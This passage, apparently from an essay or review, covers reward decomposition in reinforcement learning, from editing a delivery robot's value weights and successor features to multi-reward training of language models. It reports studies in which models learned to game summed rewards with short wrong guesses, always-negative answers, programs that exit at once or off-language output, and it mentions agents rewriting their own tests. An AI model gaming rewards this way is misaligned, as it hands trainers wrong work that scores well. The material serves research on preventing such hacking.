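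With separate values, the designers can set the unwanted component's weight to 0, which immediately changes the total in every state. The policy has not changed, so it still suggests the old actions, but the agent now gives them a low value and rejects them. Byrnes accepts that the agent might carry out some of them by habit, without consulting its values. The proposal assumes this is tolerable because the dangerous plans would be new and clever, and an agent would almost certainly consult its values while working them out.

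Byrnes also considered learning a separate policy for each component, but estimated that this would make training take several times as much computation, while the extra value outputs would add only a few percent. The estimate of a few percent looks too low, given how much more slowly SAC-D trained than SAC, especially with CAGrad.

One reader objected that slow adjustment is only a problem for agents without a model of the world. An agent that can look ahead would see that an outcome no longer brings reward and would change its plans at once. Psychologists use this difference to study mice. If the reward at the end of a maze changes, a mouse that plans ahead can switch routes quickly, while one that relies on learned values has to reach the end several times first. Byrnes only partly agreed, because both kinds of learning come in many forms. The objection is also weaker for an agent like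 MuZero, which looks some moves ahead and then relies on a learned value for everything after that, because that value is out of date once the reward changes.

Another reader pointed out that comparing plans requires a ranking, which doesn't have to come from a single number. Byrnes agreed but couldn't think of a practical alternative. Others mentioned existing research that Byrnes had missed in a brief search, especially work on successor features. In August 2021 Byrnes added that the idea still seemed good, that machine learning already had similar systems, and that the brain probably does more or less the same thing.

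### Editing the delivery robot

The delivery robot's values for deliveries, collisions and the battery are (10, −6, −1) for driving fast, (7, −1, −1) for driving slowly and (2, 0, 2) for charging. Its owner can change its choice by changing one number:

| Edit | Fast | Slow | Charge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 4 | Slow |
| Halve the collision weight | 6 | 5.5 | 4 | Fast |
| Triple the battery weight | 1 | 3 | 8 | Charge |

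The robot doesn't need any new experience for this. But the values, as in the corridor, are calculated for the old behaviour after the first action. The 8 for charging, for example, is calculated as if the robot will charge for a while and then go back to making deliveries. MacGlashan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, since reweighting the values doesn't show what to expect once the policy has adapted to the new weights.

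The outdated values still give a lower bound on the edited robot's performance. By Bellman's policy improvement theorem, an agent that always takes the action with the highest value under some policy does at least as well as that policy. Here, that policy is the old one, scored with the new weights. If the heads are accurate, the robot will earn at least 8 in this state, compared with 3 if it kept driving slowly.

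The robot could do better still if it had a second stored policy, which is to go to the charger and stay there. Under that policy, charging is worth (0, 0, 4), which comes to 12 with the battery weight tripled. The old values were a third below what was available.

In this case the robot charges either way, but a smaller edit can lead to the wrong choice. If the owner raises the battery weight from 1 to 1.3, the old values are 4.7 for driving slowly and 4.6 for charging, so the robot drives slowly, even though charging is worth 5.2 under the second policy.

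Egocentric and agnostic heads don't become outdated in this way, because the policies they assume don't depend on the weights. But their totals may have been wrong even before the weights changed.

### Choosing among stored policies

The second policy suggests a remedy, which is to store several policies and evaluate all of them under the new weights. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to do this and what it guarantees. They describe each step by a list of features φ and assume that the reward for any task is a weighted sum of them, $r=\phi^\top w$. The *successor features* of a policy π are the discounted totals of those features that the agent can expect:

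$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\phi_t\Big],\qquad Q^{\pi}_{w}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)^\top w$$

If the features are the reward components, ψ is the list of values from heads that share an assumed policy. The features can also describe other things, such as which kind of object the agent has picked up. Each entry of ψ is a general value function with one feature as its cumulant. The idea extends Peter Dayan's 1993 *successor representation*, which predicts how often the agent will visit each state.

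The agent learns successor features for several policies, each trained for a different task. Given new weights, it calculates the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value anywhere in that table:

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\,\max_i\,\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w$$

Barreto and colleagues call this *generalised policy improvement* (GPI). The agent repeats the comparison at every step, so it can follow one stored policy in one part of a building and another elsewhere. If every estimated value is within ε of the true one, they prove that

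$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)\;\ge\;\max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)-\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With perfect estimates, the combined policy does at least as well as the best stored one from every state. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula in which it always does strictly better, but that can't be right, because nothing can beat a stored policy that is already optimal. With γ = 0.9, estimates that are wrong by up to 0.1 could lower the agent's return by as much as 2.

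A second theorem compares the result with the best possible policy for the new weights w. If each stored policy is optimal for its own weights $w_j$, and $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the feature vector at any step, then

$$Q^{*}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,a)\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert+\varepsilon\Big)$$

So the agent loses little if it has already solved a task with similar weights. Suppose the robot has only its original policy, its estimates are perfect, $\phi_{\max}$ is 1 and γ is 0.9. If the battery weight rises from 1 to 1.1, the robot can lose at most 2. Tripling the weight changes it by 2 and raises the limit to 40, which is too loose to be useful for a robot whose values are around 10.

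Barreto and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation through four rooms. The agent had to reach a goal and pick up objects of three classes on the way, and the reward for each class changed at random 250 times, once every 20,000 steps. The agent with successor features earned more than twice as much reward per task as an earlier method for reusing old policies, which earned about twice as much as plain Q-learning. Versions that had to learn their features also did well.

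In another test, a simulated robot arm had to reach 12 targets but could practise on only four. As it practised on one target, it improved on all the others, including the eight it never trained on. The features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the agent was also learning predictions relevant to those eight as it practised.

### What the stored policies miss

GPI can still fail to find the best plan. Suppose an agent at a junction can leave by an exit worth (10, 0) or one worth (0, 10), and a third exit, worth (6, 6), is one step further on. The agent has two stored policies, each the best for one component, but both components are now weighted at 0.5. With γ = 0.9, either nearby exit scores 5, and walking on to the third scores 5.4. But each stored policy would turn back after the first step towards the third exit, so GPI values that step at only 4.05 and the agent takes a nearby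 exit.

A large enough set of stored policies would include the best one for every possible weighting. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* that the number of policies required often grows exponentially with the number of features. They use a smaller set and add a learned combiner, the *option keyboard*, which replaces the owner's weights with different ones in each state. At the junction, for example, the combiner could make both weights negative, so that walking on scores higher than taking a nearby exit. Positive weights at the next step would then lead the agent out by the third exit.

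Alegre and colleagues prove that their method finds a set of policies and a combiner that together are optimal for every weighting, with no more policies than the full set would need. In Minecart, a standard test with three features, it was close to optimal with two or three stored policies. In a robot-arm task, its lead over a GPI-based method grew as they increased the number of features from two to eight. Every method had the same amount of experience, and theirs had to use half of it to train the combiner.

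The combiner makes the agent harder to interpret. The weights on the values are no longer the ones the owner set, and a chart of the weighted values at the junction would make the agent look as if it were trying to avoid both kinds of reward.

All these guarantees also assume that only the reward changes. If the warehouse floor becomes slippery, the robot's collision values are wrong whatever weights its owner chooses. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to environments that respond differently to the agent's actions. The agent takes two sets of weights, one for the reward and one for how the environment behaves. The paper's version of the second theorem adds terms for the difference between the old environments and the new one. One term depends on the stored environment least similar to the new one, because any stored policy might choose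 the action.

The researchers tested the agent on a three-by-four grid, where it sometimes slips sideways and receives a small penalty for each step. It trained on four combinations of slipperiness and step penalty, then faced 620 combinations without further learning. The researchers told it the true slipperiness and penalty each time. It picked the best action in 93.6% of cases, compared with 86.7% for an earlier kind of successor-feature agent that trained on the same four combinations but couldn't take slipperiness into account.

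A third version trained with only one step cost. Its values had the largest errors, about four times those of the full method, but it still chose correctly 91.3% of the time. An agent can therefore respond well to an edit even when its values would mislead someone reading them. But the grid is tiny, and Nikulski and colleagues note that their assumptions may not hold for tasks as complex as controlling a robot.

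Other methods let people give real robots new rewards. *BFM-Zero* (2025) describes a single policy for a humanoid robot that can take a motion to copy, a goal or a reward as its instruction, without retraining. The policy converts all three into the same learned code, which makes it harder for an owner to adjust one labelled priority. *InterEvolve* (2026) keeps the priorities readable by having a language model write, test and edit short reward programs, which direct a fixed general model of movement.

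### Changing a weight during training

The weights can also change during training. MacGlashan and colleagues gradually raised the weight of the walker's falling penalty from 0.01 to 1. The falling head learned from the full penalty throughout, so it already had an estimate of the danger when the weight began to rise.

Unlike the edits to the delivery robot, this one changed the policy through further training. SAC-D's actor chooses the actions, and new weights affect those choices only as training adjusts the actor. If MacGlashan and colleagues had changed the weight after training without training the actor further, the walker would have moved exactly as before. Byrnes's proposal works immediately only because the agent uses its values whenever it compares plans.

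The schedule sped up early progress, but SAC-D eventually learned to walk well without it. This test therefore shows that changing a weight can steer learning, but not that it improves the final policy.

### Weights that follow hunger and thirst

Animals seem to change their priorities many times a day. A hungry animal looks for food and a thirsty one looks for water, often in places it already knows. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights it by the body's current need:

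$$V(s)=\sum_i m_i\,V_i(s)$$

Here $m_i$ is the need for reward type $i$. Suppose a stream is worth 1 for food and 6 for water, and a fruit tree is worth 5 for food and 2 for water. An animal with a need of 1 for food and 0.2 for water values the stream at 2.2 and the tree at 5.4. If the needs are reversed, the stream is worth 6.2 and the tree 3. The animal can switch its preference from the tree to the stream without learning anything new.

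*Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, an essay by one of the model's authors, compares the new model with the successor representation. For 1,000 places and three types of reward, the new model stores 3,000 values, while a full successor representation stores a million predictions, one for each pair of places. The successor representation is more flexible because it can evaluate any reward attached to any place, whereas the new model can evaluate only mixtures of its three reward types.

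Taking the best action under the new weights is only guaranteed to be at least as good as the old behaviour, because the model assumes a fixed policy, as the edited delivery robot does. The essay also says that this gives an optimal policy, which is too strong in general.

In experiments, animals that had always disliked very salty water sought it out the first time they were short of salt, before they had ever found it pleasant. Separate values would explain this easily. If salty water has a salt value of 5 and the weight on salt rises from −1 to 2, the water's total value changes from −5 to 10 without the animal tasting it again.

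In the discussion below the essay, one reader asked why an ordinary reinforcement learning agent couldn't produce the same behaviour by taking hunger as an input and learning to look for food when its stomach is empty. The author replied that the agent would have to experience each bodily state first, and these animals had never been short of salt. Another reader suggested that the animals imagine drinking the water and how it would feel, which would be planning and not a learned value. The author thinks planning is unlikely because evolutionarily old parts of the brain can control the response, but accepts that the experiment fits both explanations.

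A third objection concerned the broader hope expressed in the essay that policies can be mixed. A driver who averages "turn left" and "turn right" at a junction drives straight ahead. This is a good reason to combine the values and then choose one action, as the delivery robot does, instead of combining the actions.

The evidence from individual neurons is limited. Millidge and colleagues predicted that some dopamine neurons would respond more to errors about one type of reward than another. They knew of only one published experiment that could test this, and it had few recordings, all from one primate. Some neurons responded most to signals that predicted food and others to signals that predicted drink, with a gradient between the two. The neurons also responded to how much the animal valued each reward overall, so they didn't form fully separate channels. Millidge and colleagues showed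 that their model can still learn separate values from such mixed signals, and they call the test preliminary. The model also reproduces the immediate changes in behaviour and dopamine responses when an animal's needs change.

### One learner for each need

Bodily needs can also shape an agent's priorities without explicit weights. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022), a simulated agent had to keep four internal levels, such as food and water, close to a target of 5. Each level fell slowly, and the agent could raise it by going to the right part of a small grid. The agent had one life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its levels were falling.

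One version was a single DQN, rewarded for reducing its overall distance D from the four targets. The other had a separate DQN for each need. Each of these was rewarded for reducing its own distance $D_i$, and the agent took the action with the highest sum of their Q-values. Where $h_i$ is the current level of need i,

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_i(5-h_i)^4},\qquad D_i=(5-h_i)^2$$

Need affects behaviour through these rewards. Raising a level from 1 to 2 gives its learner a reward of 7, while raising it from 4 to 5 gives only 1. Every learner also received all four levels as inputs, and the two versions had about the same number of adjustable parameters.

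The single learner needed a long period of random exploration to do well, while the divided agent did as well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each learner's influence on the agent's behavior provides exploration for the others. When the agent goes to the water because it is thirsty, the food learner gets data from places it would not have steered the agent toward.

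Halfway through another run, the researchers fixed one level at 20, far above anything the agent had experienced. The divided agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single learner lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

The formula for D may explain part of this apparent support for separation. A level stuck at 20 adds 15⁴, or 50,625, under the square root. If another level then rises from 4 to 5, the single learner gets a reward of about 0.002, compared with 1 if all the other levels were on target. The separate food or water learner still gets 1. A fairer test would have given the single learner the sum of the four separate rewards, which doesn't shrink in this way.

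Both versions used a discount factor of 0.5, which Dulberg and colleagues chose because it suited the single learner best. It may also have helped the divided agent, whose learners are egocentric, because a low discount factor makes attractors less likely.

A later study by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), compared the two designs in a wider range of environments. The divided agents again explored without being made to, coped better when the environment changed, and continued to do well as the number of needs increased. The study attributes these advantages to the extra exploration and to more efficient learning within each part. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes the design as independent subagents that compete when the agent chooses an action. A designer can easily remove a need by leaving its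 learner out of the sum, which doesn't make the other learners' predictions outdated.

### What an edit leaves untouched

New weights only change how the agent chooses among the options that its policy suggests. If the delivery robot rarely needed to charge during training, its policy might never suggest a detour to the charger, and then even a very large battery weight would have no effect. The robot would need more training, or a rule that makes it consider every action.

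Changing the weights also tends to push the agent toward behavior whose predicted values are least reliable. For example, halving the collision weight makes the robot drive fast because it predicts a collision value of −6, a prediction it couldn't check while driving slowly every day. If the true value is −9, driving fast is worth 4.5 under the new weights and driving slowly is worth 5.5, so the edit led to the wrong choice.

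Setting a weight to 0 doesn't erase what the agent learned from that component. The collision head may have trained the layers it shares with the other heads to recognise people and narrow gaps. Those layers stay the same, and the delivery head continues to use them. This helps if the owner wants to restore the weight later, but the owner can't make the robot forget something by changing a weight.

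Finally, some priorities have no weight of their own. A robot with a nearly empty battery still benefits from charging when its battery weight is 0, because it can't deliver anything once it stops. The value of charging then appears under deliveries, and the owner can't reduce it without also lowering the weight on deliveries. The same applies to anything else that helps the robot deliver more parcels, such as keeping other robots away from the charger. If the designers didn't make that behavior a separate reward component, the owner has no weight to change for it.

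## Whether separate rewards are harder to exploit

Suppose the delivery robot discovers that it can get credit for many deliveries by scanning the same parcel repeatedly. A robot with one summed value learns that standing still and scanning is worth, say, 29. A robot with separate heads learns 30 for deliveries, 0 for collisions and −1 for the battery, and adds them to get the same 29, so both robots keep scanning.

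Splitting the value function does not by itself remove any exploit if the heads are accurate, evaluate the same policy and are added with fixed weights.

Separate rewards might be harder to exploit if the components measure the task better than the old reward did, if a person sees the delivery value jump to 30 and investigates, or if the aggregator is something other than a fixed weighted sum, such as a collision floor or the penalty used in attainable utility preservation. Splitting the reward does not provide this protection by itself.

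### More measures to fool, or more to please

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes how training usually compresses the many things people care about in a response into one score. Very different responses, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can then get the same score, and training favours whichever is easier to produce. Separate measures of truth, safety and clarity would leave fewer such ties.

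Suppose one grader checks final answers, another checks the reasoning, and each accepts 10% of wrong responses. If their errors are independent, both accept only 1% of wrong responses, but if a confident tone causes both to accept the same ones, the figure stays at 10%. The aggregator also matters, because when the rewards are summed with equal weights, a wrong response accepted by only one grader still gets half the reward.

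The main argument against relying on more measures is that an agent rewarded for their sum doesn't have to satisfy all of them, and each new one adds another way to earn reward. If one is much easier than the rest, the agent tends to learn it first. Wang and colleagues also attribute exploitation to the strength of the optimisation and the way policies and graders adapt to each other, and adding components removes neither cause. An agent that can rewrite its own tests may defeat several measures at once.

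### How group-relative training works

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. The advantage of response j compares its reward with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If four responses earn 2, 1, 1 and 0, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

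Practitioners usually add up the reward components before applying this formula. Because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards, giving brevity a small weight offers no protection in groups where brevity is the only difference. Suppose all eight responses in a group are wrong and only one is short. If brevity adds 1 to the reward, the short response has an advantage of 2.65. If brevity adds only 0.01, the advantage is still 2.65, because the spread shrinks by the same factor.

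GRPO has no value heads, so experiments with it test separate rewards and ways of combining them, not separate predictions. The experiments are still relevant to agents with value heads, because an agent that adds up its heads' outputs is maximising the same sum of rewards.

### A total that rose while accuracy fell

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards, each worth at most 1. The rewards were for giving a correct final answer, using the required format and staying within a length limit.

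Between training steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The other two rewards combined must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The model had learned to write wrong answers that were short and correctly formatted, which earn two of the three available points.

Yuan and colleagues call the problem *aggregation-induced reward hacking* because it comes from adding up the three rewards, none of which was faulty. A correct answer in the wrong format earns as much as a wrong answer in the right format, and the format is easier to learn. Once most responses are short and wrong, few groups contain a correct response to learn from, so the model has trouble recovering.

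The same study found a similar shortcut in a task where the model had to answer questions from retrieved documents and cite them. In one case, the documents contained the answer, a person named Rob Davies, but the model instead wrote a fluent description of the Department of Trade and Industry, with a relevant citation.

An engineer who plotted only the summed reward in the mathematics run would have seen five excellent training steps. A plot of the three components would have shown accuracy falling, and the engineer could have stopped the run. This kind of monitoring requires a record of each reward but not a value head for each, and it works only if one of the components measures what the model is losing.

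### Weights that follow the weakest component

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), recalculates the component weights during training. Each component gets a priority score $U_i$, which is the product of three factors. They are large when the component's average is below the others, when it varies a lot for its size, and when it has stopped improving. The weights of the K components are proportional to these scores and average 1:

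$$w_i=\frac{K\,U_i}{\sum_j U_j}$$

The factor that raises the weight of components with low averages is $\ln\big(1+e^{k(\bar\mu-\mu_i)}\big)$, where $\mu_i$ is the component's recent average, $\bar\mu$ is the mean of these averages, and k was 5 in the mathematics task. Suppose accuracy averages 0.2 while format and length each average 0.95. Using this factor alone and scaling the weights to sum to 3, accuracy gets a weight of 2.51 and the other two get 0.245 each. A short, correctly formatted, wrong answer then earns 0.49, while a correct answer that fails on both format and length earns 2.51.

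The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, a small language model, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. All scores are out of 100.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Training with equal weights made the model less accurate than it was before training. Adaptive weights raised accuracy by 23 points compared with equal weights, but lowered the format score by 24 points and the length score by 25. Equal weights had the higher average across the three scores, 75.4 against 66.8. Yuan and colleagues explain the drops in format and length by saying that hard problems need long reasoning, which can hit the length limit before the model completes the required format.

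Most people would accept that trade for a mathematics model. But AMRP puts more weight on whichever component lags, regardless of how much it matters, so it would push the model towards a trivial or badly designed component if that one lagged. A designer can build in a lasting preference for one component, and Yuan and colleagues warn that the method doesn't check whether the rewards are any good.

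The main results also come from single training runs, and the fixed weights favoured accuracy only mildly, so a fixed weight of 2.5 on accuracy might have done as well as adaptive weights. A weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, didn't collapse. Equal weights raised its accuracy from 8.5 to 15.9, and adaptive weights raised it to 18.6 with almost no loss on format or length. Adaptive weights gained only about half a point where the rewards tended to rise together, as scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence did.

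With equal weights, Qwen3-4B reached an accuracy of 54.3 when trained with PPO, but only 37.5 with GRPO. PPO used an ordinary critic that predicted the summed reward, so a model can avoid most of this collapse without separate value heads.

### Why a short guess can beat a real attempt

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain the collapse with a small mathematical model. Faced with a problem, a language model can try to solve it, make a short guess, or write something that earns nothing. Correctness and brevity are each worth 1. In the simplest case, a real attempt is always too long to earn the brevity reward and a guess is never right. If attempts succeed 60% of the time, the expected rewards are:

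| Response | Correctness | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Guess | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the total should guess, with or without separate value heads.

In the full model, either response has a probability η of being both correct and short. Otherwise the guess earns only the brevity reward, and the attempt earns only the correctness reward, with probability ρ. If f is the aggregator, the guess's expected advantage in reward over the attempt is

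$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big]$$

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.6, the guess earns 1.1 on average and the attempt earns 0.74. The gap shrinks as η and ρ rise, but closes only when one of them reaches 1.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then drives the probability of guessing towards 1, even if the model starts out preferring to solve the problem. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- There are two yes-or-no rewards, one prompt and three possible responses.
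- The aggregator is symmetric, so swapping the two rewards doesn't change the result.
- The aggregated reward never falls when a component rises, and one success pays more than none.
- Both η and ρ are below 1.
- Each training step follows the average update, with no random variation from sampling.

The proof relies on a response's advantage never falling when its own reward rises. The guess always earns one or two points, while the attempt sometimes earns none, so the guess has the higher expected advantage.

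The analysis assumes that the easy reward is certain, which is nearly true of brevity but not of every secondary goal. The theorem also describes where training ends, not how long it takes. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, Li and colleagues calculated that the model first moved towards solving and then needed about 10,000 updates to become 99% likely to guess. A real training run might stop before then.

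Whether guessing counts as reward hacking depends on what the designers wanted. If they value brevity as much as correctness, the guess is the better response. If they value correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the attempt in the table is worth 0.54 and the guess only 0.1.

### How different aggregators fared

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with a correctness reward and a second reward. In one test, the second reward was for responses shorter than 200 tokens (word pieces). In another, it imitated a faulty grader by rewarding any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The scores are pass@4, the share of new problems that the model solves at least once in four tries.

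| Training reward | pass@4, brevity test | Average length in tokens | pass@4, negative-answer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 other | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Minimum rate for the other reward | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 |
| Other reward only if correct | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

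The untrained model scored low, probably because many of its responses hit the 512-token limit. When a smaller model trained on the equal sum was asked for the remainder of 46⁹²⁵ divided by 21, it wrote only "1" in the answer template, but the correct answer is 4.

A low weight on negative answers did not reliably prevent exploitation. With a weight of 0.1, Qwen3-4B kept nearly all its accuracy, but the 1.7-billion-parameter version collapsed. Every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led the smaller model to give almost 100% negative answers. This fits the way GRPO cancels small weights in groups with no correct response.

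If the model receives the lower of the two rewards, a wrong guess earns nothing, and neither does a correct solution of 300 tokens. Training therefore doesn't reinforce long solutions, but the model can still earn some reward from guesses that happen to be right.

The minimum-rate rule aimed to make at least half the responses short. Once they were, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about 20 steps. The model then trained on correctness alone, but it was still writing nine-token answers at the end of training. Removing a weight can come too late to undo what the policy has learned, because a model that almost never reasons produces few good solutions for training to reinforce. Byrnes's proposal has the same weakness, since it relies on the policy to suggest better plans.

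### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is right

The last row of the table is Li and colleagues' own method, trust-anchored gating (TAG). It chooses one reward as the anchor and ignores the others unless the response earns the anchor. With correctness $R_P$ as the anchor and brevity $R_A$ as the other reward, the training reward is

$$R=R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. In the earlier example, the attempt is now worth 0.3 and the guess 0. Li and colleagues prove that, in the same simplified model, GRPO now converges to solving the problem for any positive λ, as long as attempts sometimes succeed.

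In the brevity test, TAG scored 0.581, against 0.220 for the equal sum. TAG's score was about 5 points below that of training on correctness alone, but its responses were 44% shorter. Results were similar for programming. When the second reward was for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do, training on the equal sum produced mostly programs that exited immediately. Its pass@4 was 0.108, compared with 0.585 for TAG and 0.593 for correctness alone.

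Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested gating before TAG, in *GDPO*. They used a length reward that only correct answers could earn, and they credit earlier work with the idea. For DeepSeek-R1-7B on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the gate raised accuracy under ordinary GRPO from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of responses over the length limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%.

The new part of TAG is its automatic choice of anchor. It trains a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then picks the reward whose copy has moved least from the original model. The reasoning is that the original model rarely takes shortcuts such as bare guesses, so a reward that encourages them changes it a lot. In the main tests, the copy trained on the other reward moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as the copy trained on correctness, so TAG chose correctness every time.

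If TAG chose brevity as the anchor by mistake, a long correct answer would earn 0 and a short wrong one 0.5. That is worse than the plain sum, which rewards them equally. TAG could make this mistake if the shortcut were already common. In the simplified model, a copy moves a distance of −ln p, where p is the original probability of the response that its reward favours. If the original model guesses half the time and makes a real attempt a tenth of the time, the distances are 0.69 for brevity and 2.3 for correctness, so brevity, with the shorter distance, becomes the anchor.

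Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in the model doesn't guarantee a trustworthy reward. A designer who knows that correctness comes first can avoid this risk by choosing the anchor by hand. But the anchor also has to be hard to cheat, since a program that passes its tests by recognising them would earn the full reward. The method also allows only one anchor, so it is a poor fit when, for example, safety and correctness both need priority.

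### Putting the components on the same scale

A sum can also go wrong because one component varies more than the others and dominates the advantages. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, address this by normalising each component within the group before adding them:

$$A_j=\sum_i\frac{r_{ij}-\text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{std}(r_i)}$$

In one experiment, a small Llama model was trained to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Before this training, the model failed to write in Chinese 14.7% of the time. Ordinary GRPO raised the failure rate to 68.7%, because text in other languages scored well on readability. With MO-GRPO, the rate was 5.6%.

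The researchers also added a large penalty to the readability measure for any output that wasn't Chinese. Ordinary GRPO then failed to write in Chinese only 1.2% of the time, so fixing the measure helped more than rescaling it. Doing both lowered the failure rate to 0.6%.

MO-GRPO gives every reward component equal weight. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsuitable when one component matters more than another, as with safety and style. The method can also prevent hacking by leaving the model almost unchanged. In a test where one reward favoured long responses and another penalised them, both scores barely changed.

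Liu and colleagues' GDPO uses the same normalisation and then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch. They aim to keep information that ordinary GRPO loses. If a group has two responses and one earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earned one reward or two, while GDPO doubles the advantage if it earned both.

GDPO did better than GRPO in most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.4% on AIME problems with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and fewer of its responses were too long with GDPO. But the model had scored 29.8% before this training, so GDPO shortened the responses without improving accuracy. With either method, the model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Halving the weight on the length reward made little difference until the researchers made that reward depend on a correct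 answer.

### Where the results on normalisation conflict

Li and colleagues also tested MO-GRPO on Qwen3-4B, where its pass@4 collapsed to 0.217 in the brevity test and 0.021 in the negative-answer test, no better than the plain sum.

Normalising each reward separately can favour a shortcut while the shortcut is still rare. Suppose a group has five long correct answers, two long wrong ones and one short wrong guess. Ordinary GRPO gives the guess and each correct answer the same advantage, 0.58. MO-GRPO gives the guess 1.35 and each correct answer 0.40, because the guess is the only short response in the group and so has a very high normalised brevity score.

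The studies may disagree because they tested different problems. In the translation task, the rewards varied by different amounts, which normalisation corrects. In Li and colleagues' tests, each reward was either 0 or 1, and the problem was that one was much easier to earn than the other.

Liu and colleagues' mathematics rewards were also 0 or 1, but their length limit was 4,000 tokens instead of 200, so a model could often answer correctly within the limit. Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, but their calculations suggest that being able to satisfy both conditions matters. With ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO always moved away from solving when η was below about 0.18. Above that, the result depended on where the model started.

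Yuan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their length reward allowed up to 2,800 tokens, and with equal weights, accuracy was 52.5 with GDPO and 37.5 with GRPO. But the three studies also used different models and data, and none varied only the length limit.

### Better measures, with or without separate heads

Separate heads can also improve the reward model itself. In training from human feedback, language models often learn to write longer responses that are no better, because the reward model tends to score longer responses higher. *ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two heads, one trained to capture length and the other quality. Only the quality head's score is then used to train the language model, so there is no length score to exploit. This gave a better trade-off between quality and length than adjusting the usual training settings.

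*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* reports a less favourable result. Its experiments used prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, and scores from a larger reward model in place of human judgement. Those scores fell when a language model was trained on ODIN's score, but rose modestly when ODIN was used only to pick the best of several responses. The paper concludes that correcting for length alone is not enough.

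The paper's own reward model has one head for overall preference and others for attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, all trained on shared layers. It was more robust than ODIN and the other reward models tested. But using the overall head alone worked about as well as averaging it with the attribute heads. The attribute ratings seem to have helped mainly by improving the shared layers during training, as an auxiliary task does.

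The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a high overall score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. One attribute can still have a low score if the others make up for it.

Adding a measure can also make results worse. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model and an attribute model separately, then averaged their scores. The averaged score worked well for training, but it was worse than the ordinary reward model alone at picking the best of many responses, because the attribute model was less accurate.

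A reward model can be made somewhat harder to exploit without separate outputs. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) train several specialised parts inside a reward model, then merge them into one network that gives a single score. Language models trained on this score were less prone to reward hacking than those trained on an ordinary reward model's score, but their quality, as judged by a larger reward model, still declined somewhat after peaking.

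The image-generation model in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* has a separate value head for each reward. When it was rewarded only for including the objects named in the prompt, it often produced the right objects with simple or missing backgrounds. Adding a reward based on human preferences made the scenes richer, and reward hacking was milder and began later. Reward hacking could still become dominant with long enough training, so the researchers recommend stopping early.

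That comparison changed the number of rewards as well as the number of heads. The added reward covered things the original ignored, such as the picture's overall look. A single head predicting the sum of both rewards would have had the same objective. The researchers also tried penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. This slowed the hacking, but once the model reached a similar reward, its pictures had similar faults.
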